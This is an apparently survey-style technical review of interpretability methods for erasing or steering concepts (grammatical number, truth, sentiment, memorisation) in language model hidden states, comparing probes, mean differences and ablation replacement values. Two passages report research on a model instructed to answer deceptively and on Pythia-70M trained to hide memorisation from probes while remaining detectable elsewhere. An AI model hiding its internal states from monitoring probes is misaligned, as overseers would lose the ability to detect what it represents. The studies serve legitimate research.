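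Separate encodings mean that a direction fitted on nouns may fail to erase number from a verb's hidden state. They also offer another possible explanation for the results by layer in Canby and colleagues' experiment. Those edits always changed the masked verb's state, even in early layers where BERT may still have been reading number mainly from the noun. Linear edits could do badly in those layers because they change the wrong position, even if BERT encodes number linearly.

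CausalGym's scores, which use the best position in each layer, are consistent with this reading. In the corrected runs, changing a single linear direction had nearly as much effect as changing the whole hidden state, averaged over all layers. But CausalGym tests Pythia, a different kind of model, on templates much simpler than Wikipedia text. Repeating Canby and colleagues' early-layer edits on the subject noun would test this reading more directly.

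## Truth and sentiment: trained probes against mean differences

In CausalGym's published scores, the probe direction does better than the mean difference on subject–verb agreement. Experiments on truth and sentiment mostly show the reverse. The mean difference often works better than a trained probe's weights for making a model treat a false statement as true or describe an experience more favourably. Most of these experiments add a direction to the hidden state instead of removing one, so they are only indirect evidence about erasure.

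### Filters and patterns

In 2014, Haufe and colleagues distinguished filters from patterns in studies that decode brain activity, and this distinction helps explain the difference. A filter is a set of weights that turns many recordings into one score, while a pattern describes how the recordings change when the signal changes. An electrode that picks up only background noise isn't part of the pattern, but it can have a large weight in the filter because subtracting its reading reduces the noise in the other electrodes' readings. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* therefore converts a classifier's weights before interpreting them as brain activity.

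A probe direction is a filter, and the mean difference is a pattern. To convert a filter w into its pattern a, multiply it by Σₕ, the covariance matrix of all the hidden states:

a = Σₕw.

Each entry of a is the covariance between one coordinate of the hidden state and the probe's score. The full formula for several filters, given in *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes*, also multiplies by the inverse covariance of the scores. With a single filter, this factor is a number, so it doesn't affect the direction.

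For LDA, the pattern is exactly the mean difference. The covariance of all the data has two parts, the covariance Σ within each class and the spread between the class means. If a share π of the examples belongs to one class, then

Σₕ = Σ + π(1 − π)ΔμΔμᵀ.

Multiplying the LDA filter Σ⁻¹Δμ by this matrix gives

ΣₕΣ⁻¹Δμ = Δμ + π(1 − π)Δμ(ΔμᵀΣ⁻¹Δμ) = [1 + π(1 − π)ΔμᵀΣ⁻¹Δμ]Δμ.

The bracketed term is positive, so the result points along Δμ. In the first two-coordinate example, the filter (1, −0.8) becomes (1.36, 0), which sets the noise-cancelling coordinate to zero.

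The identity holds only for LDA. For any other filter the product is Σw + π(1 − π)(Δμ·w)Δμ, which lies along the mean difference only if Σw does. Converting the weights of a maximum-margin probe therefore usually gives a direction that differs from both the probe direction and the mean difference.

The distinction matters for editing. Adding the filter to a hidden state raises the probe's score more than adding any other vector of the same length, but a change in the text would not normally move the state in that direction. The later layers of a frozen model have learned to respond to changes that text produces.

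### Directions for truth

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied how Meta's LLaMA-2 models represent whether a statement is true. They wrote simple statements from templates, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", along with negated versions, number comparisons and Spanish translations.

To find where the models represent whether a statement is true, Marks and Tegmark ran a prompt that ended by asking whether Chicago is in Canada. They then replaced one hidden state at a time with the corresponding state from the same prompt about Toronto, which is in Canada. Replacing states above the statement's last word and closing punctuation strongly affected whether the model preferred "TRUE" to "FALSE", and they took their directions from these states.

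Marks and Tegmark argue that logistic regression can miss the truth direction even when no other feature in the data correlates with truth. This can happen when another feature varies independently of truth, along a direction that isn't orthogonal to the truth direction. The logistic probe then tilts away from the truth direction to reduce that feature's effect on its score, and so learns what Haufe and colleagues call a filter. Marks and Tegmark instead use the mean difference. They correct it by the inverse covariance, which turns it into LDA, only when they classify new data of the same kind.

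Marks and Tegmark found that probes based on the mean difference classified statements about as well as other probes. They then edited the models' hidden states to make the models treat false statements as true, and true ones as false. Edits along the mean difference changed the output more than edits along the other probes' directions. These edits shifted the hidden states from one class towards the other instead of removing a direction.

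Their plots suggest a problem for erasing either direction. In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separate in the opposite direction from those of the form "x is smaller than y". In a dataset with equal numbers of both, the two mean differences would largely cancel. Mean projection could then equalize the overall class means but leave truth readable within each kind of statement. In LLaMA-2-70B, both kinds separate in the same direction.

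Features correlated with truth can affect the direction here too. For statements about cities, truth has a correlation of 0.85 with the log-probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the text. For the negated versions, the correlation is −0.63, because the model still gives "France" a high probability after "The city of Paris is not in". A mean difference computed from the affirmative statements alone would partly represent how strongly a city and a country are associated. Marks and Tegmark therefore also fitted directions on both sets together, where such associations tend to cancel.

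### Directions for sentiment

For sentiment, the choice of method at first seemed to matter little. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) fitted directions to the hidden states of adjectives in templated movie reviews, such as "I thought this movie was horrible, I hated it." They used the mean difference, a logistic probe, PCA, k-means and DAS, which trains a direction on the model's output.

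The table combines two of their experiments. The cosines come from the first layer of GPT-2 small. The other columns show how often a swap along each direction reversed Pythia-1.4b's preference between positive and negative words, at the best layer for each method. The Treebank consists of phrases from real movie reviews.

| Method | Cosine with mean difference | Reversed, templated reviews (%) | Reversed, Treebank (%) |
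|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 1.000 | 81.8 | 17.4 |
| Logistic probe | 0.991 | 86.4 | 16.8 |
| PCA | 0.946 | 72.7 | 12.3 |
| DAS | 0.869 | 100.0 | 53.5 |
| k-means | 0.831 | 72.7 | 14.8 |
| Random | 0.005 | 0.0 | 0.6 |

The probe and the mean difference had almost the same effect. Every percentage for the templated reviews is a multiple of 1/22, which would fit a test of 22 pairs, so the probe's lead there may be a single pair. On the Treebank, the mean difference leads by about 3 of 460 pairs. The two directions are probably similar because the adjectives come from nearly identical sentences, which leaves little unrelated variation for a probe to cancel.

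The probe direction and the mean difference are less than 8 degrees apart, but they perform differently. Tigges and colleagues used each direction to pick out strongly positive and negative words in ordinary web text. GPT-4 judged the probe right 89% of the time and the mean difference 80%. The mean difference is better for erasure, though. The cosine between the two directions is 0.991, so projecting out the probe direction would leave 13% of the length of the mean difference, and linear erasure would be incomplete.

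Tigges and colleagues also removed the sentiment direction while a model classified Treebank reviews, and the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy. This is good evidence that the model uses the information in that direction. But it doesn't show how the five ways of finding the direction rank, or how much sentiment a new probe could still read after the removal. One direction may not hold all the sentiment information. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) examines whether the difference between positive and negative versions of the same event also depends on how the sentiment is used.

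### From the probe to the mean difference in steps

Comparing a probe with the mean difference tests only two directions, and one of them may look better simply because it disturbs the model more. Sadeghi and Becker addressed both problems in LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They compared a whole family of directions:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ.

As λ grows, λI outweighs the covariance and w_λ approaches the mean difference. A smaller λ lets w_λ use the covariance more to cancel noise, though it never quite becomes the LDA direction because Σ has no inverse here. Sadeghi and Becker measured λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension, and tested 13 values from 0.001τ to 1,000τ, plus the mean difference itself.

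They used each direction in two ways. As a probe, it scored held-out texts, and they measured how reliably it ranked texts with the concept above texts without it (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). For steering, they added it to the hidden state:

h' = h + a‖h‖w_λ,

where ‖h‖ is the length of h and a sets the strength. The steering effect for truthfulness is the change in how strongly the model prefers a true answer to the likeliest false one. For sentiment, it is the change in the log-odds of words such as "great" against words such as "terrible".

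To compare the directions fairly, they held the side effect of each edit constant. They measured how much each edit changed the model's next-token probabilities on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia, using the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when nothing changes. They then measured each direction's steering effect at the strength that produced the same small divergence. The edits could still disturb the task itself by different amounts.

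The truthfulness data came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and the sentiment data came from 2,000 Yelp reviews. The directions were computed from half of each set and tested on the other half. In all six combinations of model and concept, probing scores peaked at 0.96 to 0.98 near λ = τ and fell to between 0.60 and 0.89 at the mean difference. Steering worked best with λ between 10τ and 316τ.

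The table gives steering effects as multiples of the mean difference's effect. In the main runs, the probe and the steering edit used different texts. For sentiment, the probe's input was up to 120 words of a review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and the phrase "Overall, the experience was". A second set of runs used the same texts for both. Sadeghi and Becker used one part of the test data to choose the best direction and the other part to measure its effect.

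| Concept | Model | λ = τ, main texts | λ = τ, matched texts | Best direction, main texts | Best direction, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | LLaMA | 0.21 | 0.29 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| | Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| | Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment | LLaMA | 0.76 | 0.22 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| | Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| | Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

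For truthfulness in LLaMA and Qwen, a direction close to the best probe had at most 29% of the mean difference's effect. For sentiment, the probe seemed to steer fairly well, and an intermediate direction seemed to beat the mean difference by 27% to 56%. Matching the texts removed most of this advantage. Gemma's results for truthfulness moved the other way, mainly because the mean difference's effect fell from 0.56 to 0.19.

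Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, with six directions instead of fourteen. For each of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, they found the range of directions whose probing score was within one standard error of the best, and did the same for steering. The steering range was closer to the mean difference than the probing range was in 59 combinations. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of LLaMA, where the mean difference had almost no effect. The two ranges overlapped in four of the 59, so the evidence that the best directions for probing and steering differ is clearer in the other 55. The 60 combinations come from the same three models and two datasets, so the results are far from independent.

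The separation also held when Sadeghi and Becker rotated the hidden state towards the direction instead of adding the direction to it. Steering again worked better along directions nearer the mean difference in the four cases where the rotation could produce the same side effect. The separation was weaker for a third concept, whether the model could answer a question correctly. Steering towards "unknown" along a probe-like direction made LLaMA abstain on 32 more of every 100 uncertain errors, compared with 44 more for the mean difference, but in Qwen and Gemma the two directions did about equally well.

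A simple calculation predicts much of the steering result. It assumes that only the part of the push along the mean difference affects behaviour. The probe-like directions have a cosine of 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, so under this assumption most of a push along them has no effect. They disturb neutral text less, so the push can be 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong, but that isn't enough to compensate. In each of the six combinations, the predicted and measured effects had a correlation of 0.91 to 1.00 across directions. The prediction was too low for sentiment in LLaMA and Qwen, where other parts of the push evidently also helped.

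### What the steering results imply for removal

Sadeghi and Becker tested adding a direction, not erasing one. Changing behaviour by adding a direction doesn't show that removing it would erase the concept, and the same is true of the swaps in CausalGym.

Projecting out a direction whose cosine with the mean difference is 0.25 to 0.46 would leave 89% to 97% of the mean difference's length. Removing the direction that detects truthfulness almost perfectly would therefore barely reduce the gap between the class means, and new probes could probably still detect the concept. Removing an intermediate direction that steers better than the mean difference would also leave part of the gap.

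Projecting out the mean difference would close the gap between the class means on the data used to compute it, but the side effects could be large. A probing score as low as 0.60 means that texts in the same class vary a great deal along that direction, and the projection would remove this variation too. In Gemma, Sadeghi and Becker found that the mean difference has a large component that helps neither probing nor steering. LEACE would close the same gap with a smaller change.

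### Removing a probe direction from Minerva-7B

Two experiments from 2026 remove a direction for truth, but neither compares a trained probe with a mean difference in the same model. Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, studied Minerva-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on Italian and English. For each of 25 facts, they embedded a falsehood in five kinds of prompt. One kind merely presupposes the falsehood, as in a question about the population of "London, capital of France".

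Minerva gave wrong answers to 29 of the 125 prompts. In 25 of these cases, the true answer was still among the ten highest-scoring words when Davide and Collovà used a Jacobian lens to translate Minerva's intermediate hidden states into vocabulary. The lens is a linear estimate of how a change in a hidden state affects each word's final score. It also gives a direction for any word, including the false one in the prompt.

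Davide and Collovà projected this false-word direction out of the hidden states at every position in layers 19 to 29 and let the model answer again. They compared this direction with four others, one of them from a logistic probe trained to detect false premises. The probe's training data contained 640 prompts about 64 other facts, and each false premise had a true counterpart.

| Direction removed | Correct answers restored (of 25) | Answers changed (of 25) |
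|---|---|---|
| False word | 11 | 22 |
| True word | 0 | 12 |
| Random | 0 | 7 |
| Unrelated word | 0 | 3 |
| Probe for false premises | 0 | 3 |

Two people judged the results for the false word and the random direction without knowing which edit had produced each answer. For the false word, they agreed on whether the edit had corrected the answer in 84% of cases. The zeros in the other rows come from an automatic check, which tends to overcount corrections. Removing the probe direction changed only three answers, so it can't have corrected more than three.

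Davide and Collovà conclude that being able to decode a concept doesn't imply causal control over what the model writes. The experiments described earlier support that conclusion, but this one provides weaker evidence for it than the contrast between 11 and 0 suggests.

The false-word direction changes from prompt to prompt and is designed to affect the score of one particular word, so removing it should make that word less likely. The probe direction instead represents a general property, whether a premise is false. A model that used this property would use it to notice falsehoods, so removing the direction should make the model accept more of them, but the test used only prompts on which Minerva had already accepted a falsehood.

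A better test would remove the probe direction on the 96 prompts that Minerva answered correctly despite the falsehood. This would show whether Minerva's correct answers depend on that direction when a prompt contains a false premise. Davide and Collovà removed the true-word direction on these prompts and on 20 controls without a falsehood, which Minerva had also answered correctly. The true answer disappeared from 99 of the 116 responses.

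The edit also targeted layers where the probe was less accurate. Its accuracy was only about 61% in layers 19 to 29, compared with 77% at layer 10 and 50% for chance. Projecting out a direction that barely detects the property is unlikely to remove much of it. In addition, 18 of the 25 prompts presupposed the falsehood, so the results are weak evidence about other ways of misleading the model.

### Splitting a truth direction into features

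In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively when asked whether factual statements were true or false. Projecting out a truth direction at layer 20 changed 18.1% of the model's answers, averaged over five runs with 600 statements each.

This doesn't contradict the null result in Minerva, because the direction is closer to a mean difference than to the weights of a trained classifier. Tiwari and colleagues took it from earlier work, which predicts the hidden states from the labels rather than the reverse. They regressed the states on whether a statement is true and whether it is negated, and kept the part due to truth. In a balanced dataset, that part points along the difference between the average hidden states for true and false statements. The direction is a pattern, although they also use it as a probe.

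They avoided logistic regression because its weights depended too much on the training settings. Training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100% whatever the penalty on large weights. But of the 30 features that mattered most to the unpenalized probe, about 23 remained in the top 30 under a mild penalty and only about 4 under the strongest. Projecting out a logistic probe's direction could therefore remove quite different things depending on the penalty, even when the probes have similar accuracy.

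The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of 16,384. If feature i has direction dᵢ and activity fᵢ, it contributes fᵢ(w·dᵢ) to the score along w. Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features by the size of w·dᵢ, which measures how closely each one lines up with the truth direction, and, separately, by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to small changes in their activity. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, though chance would give fewer than one.

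They then subtracted groups of 16 features from the hidden states and counted how many answers changed.

| What the edit removed | Answers changed (%) |
|---|---|
| Whole truth direction | 18.1 |
| 16 features chosen by alignment and activity | 17.6 |
| 16 features high on both lists | 12.1 |
| 16 features most aligned with the direction | 6.8 |
| 16 random features | 0.7 |

Removing the features most aligned with the truth direction had a fairly small effect, even though it took away 13.9% of the hidden states' length, against 5.7% for the features that ranked high on both alignment and activity. Choosing features by both measures nearly tripled the effect of choosing by alignment alone, probably because a feature can align closely with the truth direction but contribute almost nothing if it is rarely active on these statements. Multiplying a filter by the covariance makes a similar correction,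 since it also combines the weights with how the data vary.

The gap between the groups narrowed when Tiwari and colleagues chose the features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Features high on both lists changed 12.2% of answers, while an equal number of features that ranked high only for alignment changed 8.5%. Random features still changed only 1%. The groups therefore stayed in the same order, but the features that ranked high only for alignment also had a clear effect on behaviour.

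It is less certain that these features affect the answer by carrying information about truth. In one run with 800 statements, removing the features high on both lists changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Part of this imbalance arises because the model had answered "True" 710 times before the edit. The accuracies before and after the edit, 40.3% and 33.0%, imply that between 70 and 74 of the 86 changes were on true statements. Losing evidence of truth would produce this pattern, but a model told to lie may already have been less sure of answering "True" to true statements. An edit that lowered the score for "True" equally on all statements would then change those answers first too. Reporting the average change in the score separately for true and false statements would distinguish the two explanations.

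## Layer, token position and replacement value

Removing the same direction can have different effects depending on the layer, the tokens edited and the value that replaces the removed component. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, removed a direction for memorised text from one layer of Pythia-70M. The model still reproduced the text, and the property partly reappeared in later layers.

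### Memorised text in Pythia-70M

Pythia-70M can continue the MIT software licence almost word for word from its opening. Rupa and Andy collected seven texts that the model had memorised and wrote an unmemorised paraphrase of each in the same style. They put each text after 24 neutral openings and trained a logistic probe on the last token's hidden state to tell memorised texts from paraphrases. They always tested the probe on a text left out of its training, so it could not succeed by recognising particular words. They defined the memorisation gap as the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of the same procedure at separating two sets of unmemorised paraphrases.

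The gap was largest at depth four, after the fourth of the model's six layers. Projecting out the probe direction there lowered the gap from 0.643 to 0.161. It had partly recovered by depth six, but its average over the six layers still fell from 0.323 to 0.193. The edit can't affect the first three layers, so these averages imply that the reductions at depths five and six add up to about 0.30, compared with 0.48 at depth four.

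Recall hardly changed. The average log-probability of the memorised texts fell by 0.053 to 0.116 nats per token, so the model gave each token, on average, 89% to 95% of its former probability. On other text, it fell by 0.025 nats. Over a 50-token passage, a loss of 0.116 nats per token makes the exact wording about 330 times less likely, but the correct token can still be the most likely one at every step. Rupa and Andy conclude that the probe direction is causally separable from recall.

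That conclusion needs some caution because the paper reports no random-direction control for this edit, so it is unclear whether the extra loss on memorised text is specific to the direction. The gap also doesn't measure memorisation alone, since even an untrained Pythia-70M has an average gap of 0.188. However, the untrained model's gap disappears by depth six, where the trained model's is still 0.241.

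### Rebuilt or never used

Recall could survive because later layers rebuild the property before the model uses it, or because recall never depended on that direction. The partial recovery at depth six is compatible with both explanations.

The second explanation is plausible because a probe that works on texts outside its training set must detect something that memorised texts have in common. To recite the MIT licence, the model needs that licence's particular words, which a general signal of familiarity doesn't supply. Rupa and Andy trained a small transformer to recall nine secrets, then edited the weights that store them. The probability of recall fell from 0.978 to less than 0.0001, yet the probe still scored 100%. The signal can therefore persist without recall, but this doesn't prove the reverse.

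The property may also have survived the edit at depth four. Each probe was trained on 288 hidden states of 512 numbers each. Many directions could therefore separate the training examples, and removing one would leave others. In a separate test at depths four to six, Rupa and Andy had to remove four directions before a new probe's accuracy fell below 55%. The recovery at depth six may therefore come from layers after depth four amplifying what the edit left behind.

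Removing the property at every depth from four to six, with directions fitted at each, would help separate the explanations. If recall then collapsed while a matched random control left it intact, rebuilding would be the better explanation. Concept scrubbing uses this approach for part of speech. Rupa and Andy removed directions at several depths of Pythia-70M, but they report the effect on five general benchmarks, not on recall. No score changed by more than 2.9 points. The unedited model was already within two points of guessing on three of the five, so those scores had little room to fall.

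### How a property can return

If an edit covers only some tokens, attention in a later layer can copy the property back from the others. For example, it can restore grammatical number erased at a verb by copying it from the subject. Editing every position at the chosen layer prevents this, but only if the direction captures the property at every position. A direction fitted on the last token may miss the same property elsewhere.

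Rupa and Andy found such a failure when they trained Pythia-70M to hide memorisation from probes on the last token. New probes on hidden states averaged over all tokens still scored between 91% and 96% at depths three to five. When they trained the model on these averages instead, the scores fell to between 55% and 57%, and the loss of recall grew from 3.25 to 4.84 nats per token. These figures come from a retrained model, but they show that hiding a property at one position can leave it readable at others.

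A layer can also recompute the property from information the edit left alone. For example, a hidden state that still identifies the word "the" implies a determiner, even if no linear probe can read part of speech directly. Elazar and colleagues tested recovery in BERT by using INLP to remove coarse part of speech at one layer, then training new probes at every later layer. They did not edit BERT's special tokens, such as the one that opens a sentence, so later layers could also have recovered part of speech by attending to those tokens.

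When BERT could see the word it had to predict, removal at any of the first seven layers lowered the accuracy of probes at later layers by only 6 to 13 points, while removal at higher layers lowered it by 17 to 46 points. With the word masked, early removal was harder to reverse. After an edit at layer 2, probes at later layers scored 33% to 42%, compared with 32% for always guessing the most common class.

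The effect on word prediction follows a similar pattern. With the word visible, removing part of speech did the most damage at layer 11, where accuracy fell by 41 points. With the word masked, the damage was greatest around layer 3 and at layer 12, the last layer, where no later layer can restore the property. Early edits may therefore look harmless in the visible setting partly because BERT recovers the property in later layers, though here too INLP removed different numbers of dimensions in different experiments.

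### Compensation by later components

Behaviour can recover even if the erased property does not. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ran a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport an athlete plays, and replaced one attention layer's output with that layer's output on other prompts. After the edit, a later attention layer often contributed more to the model's original answer, and late feed-forward layers, which normally lower that answer's score, lowered it less. When the edited layer was in the middle of the network, these changes restored about 70% of the lost score.

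Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single attention heads on ordinary text. They compared a head's direct contribution to the correct word's score with how much that score fell when they replaced the head's output. If a head contributes 0.5 but replacing its output lowers the score by only 0.2, later parts of the model have compensated for the other 0.3. They found this self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so replacing a useful head's output improved the prediction.

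Both experiments removed the output of whole components, which is a much larger edit than projecting out one direction. McGrath and colleagues left open whether the same effect exists for individual features. Both experiments also measured direct contributions to the output. According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), this kind of measure gets worse in layers farther from the output, which is why researchers have found compensating components only in late layers.

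*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) suggests that compensation depends on what an experimenter removes. It describes a search for backup heads, which take over when a particular set of three heads is missing. Removing those three heads identified the backups with a ranking score of about 0.94, where 0.5 is chance. Removing other sets of three heads caused similar damage but gave a score of 0.40. If directions behave in the same way, removing a random direction as a control may not trigger the compensation that removing the probe direction does. The comparison would then underestimate how much the model relies on the property.

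Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, come closer to the case of a single direction. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. In Llama 3.1 8B, they varied how much of one layer's contribution reached the next. Doubling the contribution strengthened the reversal. When they removed it, the next layer sometimes added a vector pointing in the same direction as the missing contribution, partly replacing it. They caution that such a large edit creates states that never occur normally, and that the replacement may have a different cause from the reversal.

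Patrawala and colleagues also estimated how a layer responds to small changes in its input. Along some directions the response is about −1, so the layer cancels the change. If a projection subtracts 2 along such a direction, the layer adds about 2 more than it otherwise would, and the state after the layer is nearly the same as it would be without the edit. The layer would have cancelled the original component too, so this only resembles repair. A probe could therefore read a property along that direction at one layer even though little of the component survives the next. This could contribute to the gap between readable and fragile layers in small sequence models, but they didn't test Pythia, and they found no such cancellation in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models.

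### Zero is not a neutral value

Instead of setting the component along ŵ to zero, an edit can set it to a chosen constant c:

h' = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ + cŵ.

Suppose that the components of two equally common classes average 4 and 6, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each class. Setting every component to either 5 or 0 completely removes the difference between the classes, but 0 is eight standard deviations below the lower class mean. The average squared change is 1.25 when the replacement value is 5 and 26.25 when it is 0.

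The replacement value makes no difference to a new linear probe, but it can change what a frozen component computes. For example, a unit might subtract 3 from its input and output 0 if the result is negative, with an output that normally averages about 1 for one class and 3 for the other. Replacing its input with 5 makes it output 2 for every token, while replacing it with 0, as projection does, makes it output 0 for every token. If other computations depend on that unit being active, projection will damage the model's behaviour even if the model never uses the class.

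The mean can also be an unnatural value. Here the overall mean of 5 lies two standard deviations from both class means, so few real tokens have a value near it. Copying the component from a randomly chosen token would give a realistic value, but half the tokens would receive a value from the wrong class. Later components would then get wrong information about the class instead of none.

### The effect of normalisation

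Many language models, including Pythia and Llama, rescale the hidden state to a standard size before each block, so an edit that shortens the state causes everything that remains to be enlarged. Suppose the component along ŵ is 5 and the rest of the state has length 12, so the total length is 13. Projection reduces the length to 12, and normalisation then makes every other component about 8% larger than it would have been without the edit. Replacing the component with its mean, also 5 in this example, avoids this for the average token.

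Rushing and Nanda replaced the output of an attention head in the last layer of Pythia-160M and examined the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most to the correct word. Normalisation enlarged the rest of the state on all of these tokens when they replaced the output with zero, on 98.75% when they used its mean, and on 90.66% when they used the head's output from other text. They estimate that this rescaling makes up for roughly 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, but treat the figure as a rough guide.

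Rushing and Nanda suggest either avoiding zero replacement or freezing normalisation, which means reusing the scale from the unedited run. Freezing can undermine erasure because the original scale can reveal the erased class. In the example, the average token's length is 12.6 in one class and 13.4 in the other. Dividing by those lengths after the edit would make the remaining components about 6% larger in the first class, restoring some of the information that the edit removed.

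### How much damage comes from the replacement

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, divide the damage from an edit into deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information the model needed. Spoofing is the harm the replacement value causes when it resembles a different input or conflicts with the rest of the state. To reduce spoofing, they use gradient descent to find the constant replacement value that keeps the model's predictions closest to the originals.

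In theory, no replacement chosen independently of the input can do less damage on average than the best constant. The average loss from a random replacement is an average over constants, so at least one constant must do as well or better. The best constant gives the model no more information about the input than zero, the mean or a random value does, so any extra damage from those replacements comes from spoofing.

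Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, using sentences that the model must complete with the correct one of two names. They edited attention heads and feed-forward blocks one at a time. The table compares the damage from each method with that from the best constant. It also shows how closely each method's ranking of the components matches the ranking from a more targeted edit, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names.

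| Replacement | Best constant's damage as a share of this method's (median, %) | Rank correlation with the targeted edit |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1 | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0 | 0.825 |
| Output from a random prompt | 17.7 | 0.828 |
| Best constant | 100 | 0.907 |

For the median component, about 89% of the damage from zero replacement came from the choice of value and was avoidable, compared with 67% for mean replacement. Zero also gave the least reliable ranking, so the mean is a better default.

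The best constant could make a component look less important than it is. Li and Janson fit the constant to the task's prompts, so it can supply information common to all of them, such as the fact that a name should come next. These figures also come from replacing whole components, and the penalty for using zero should be smaller for a direction where the average activation is already close to zero. Experimenters can check this by reporting the average activation along the direction and repeating the projection with that average in place of zero.
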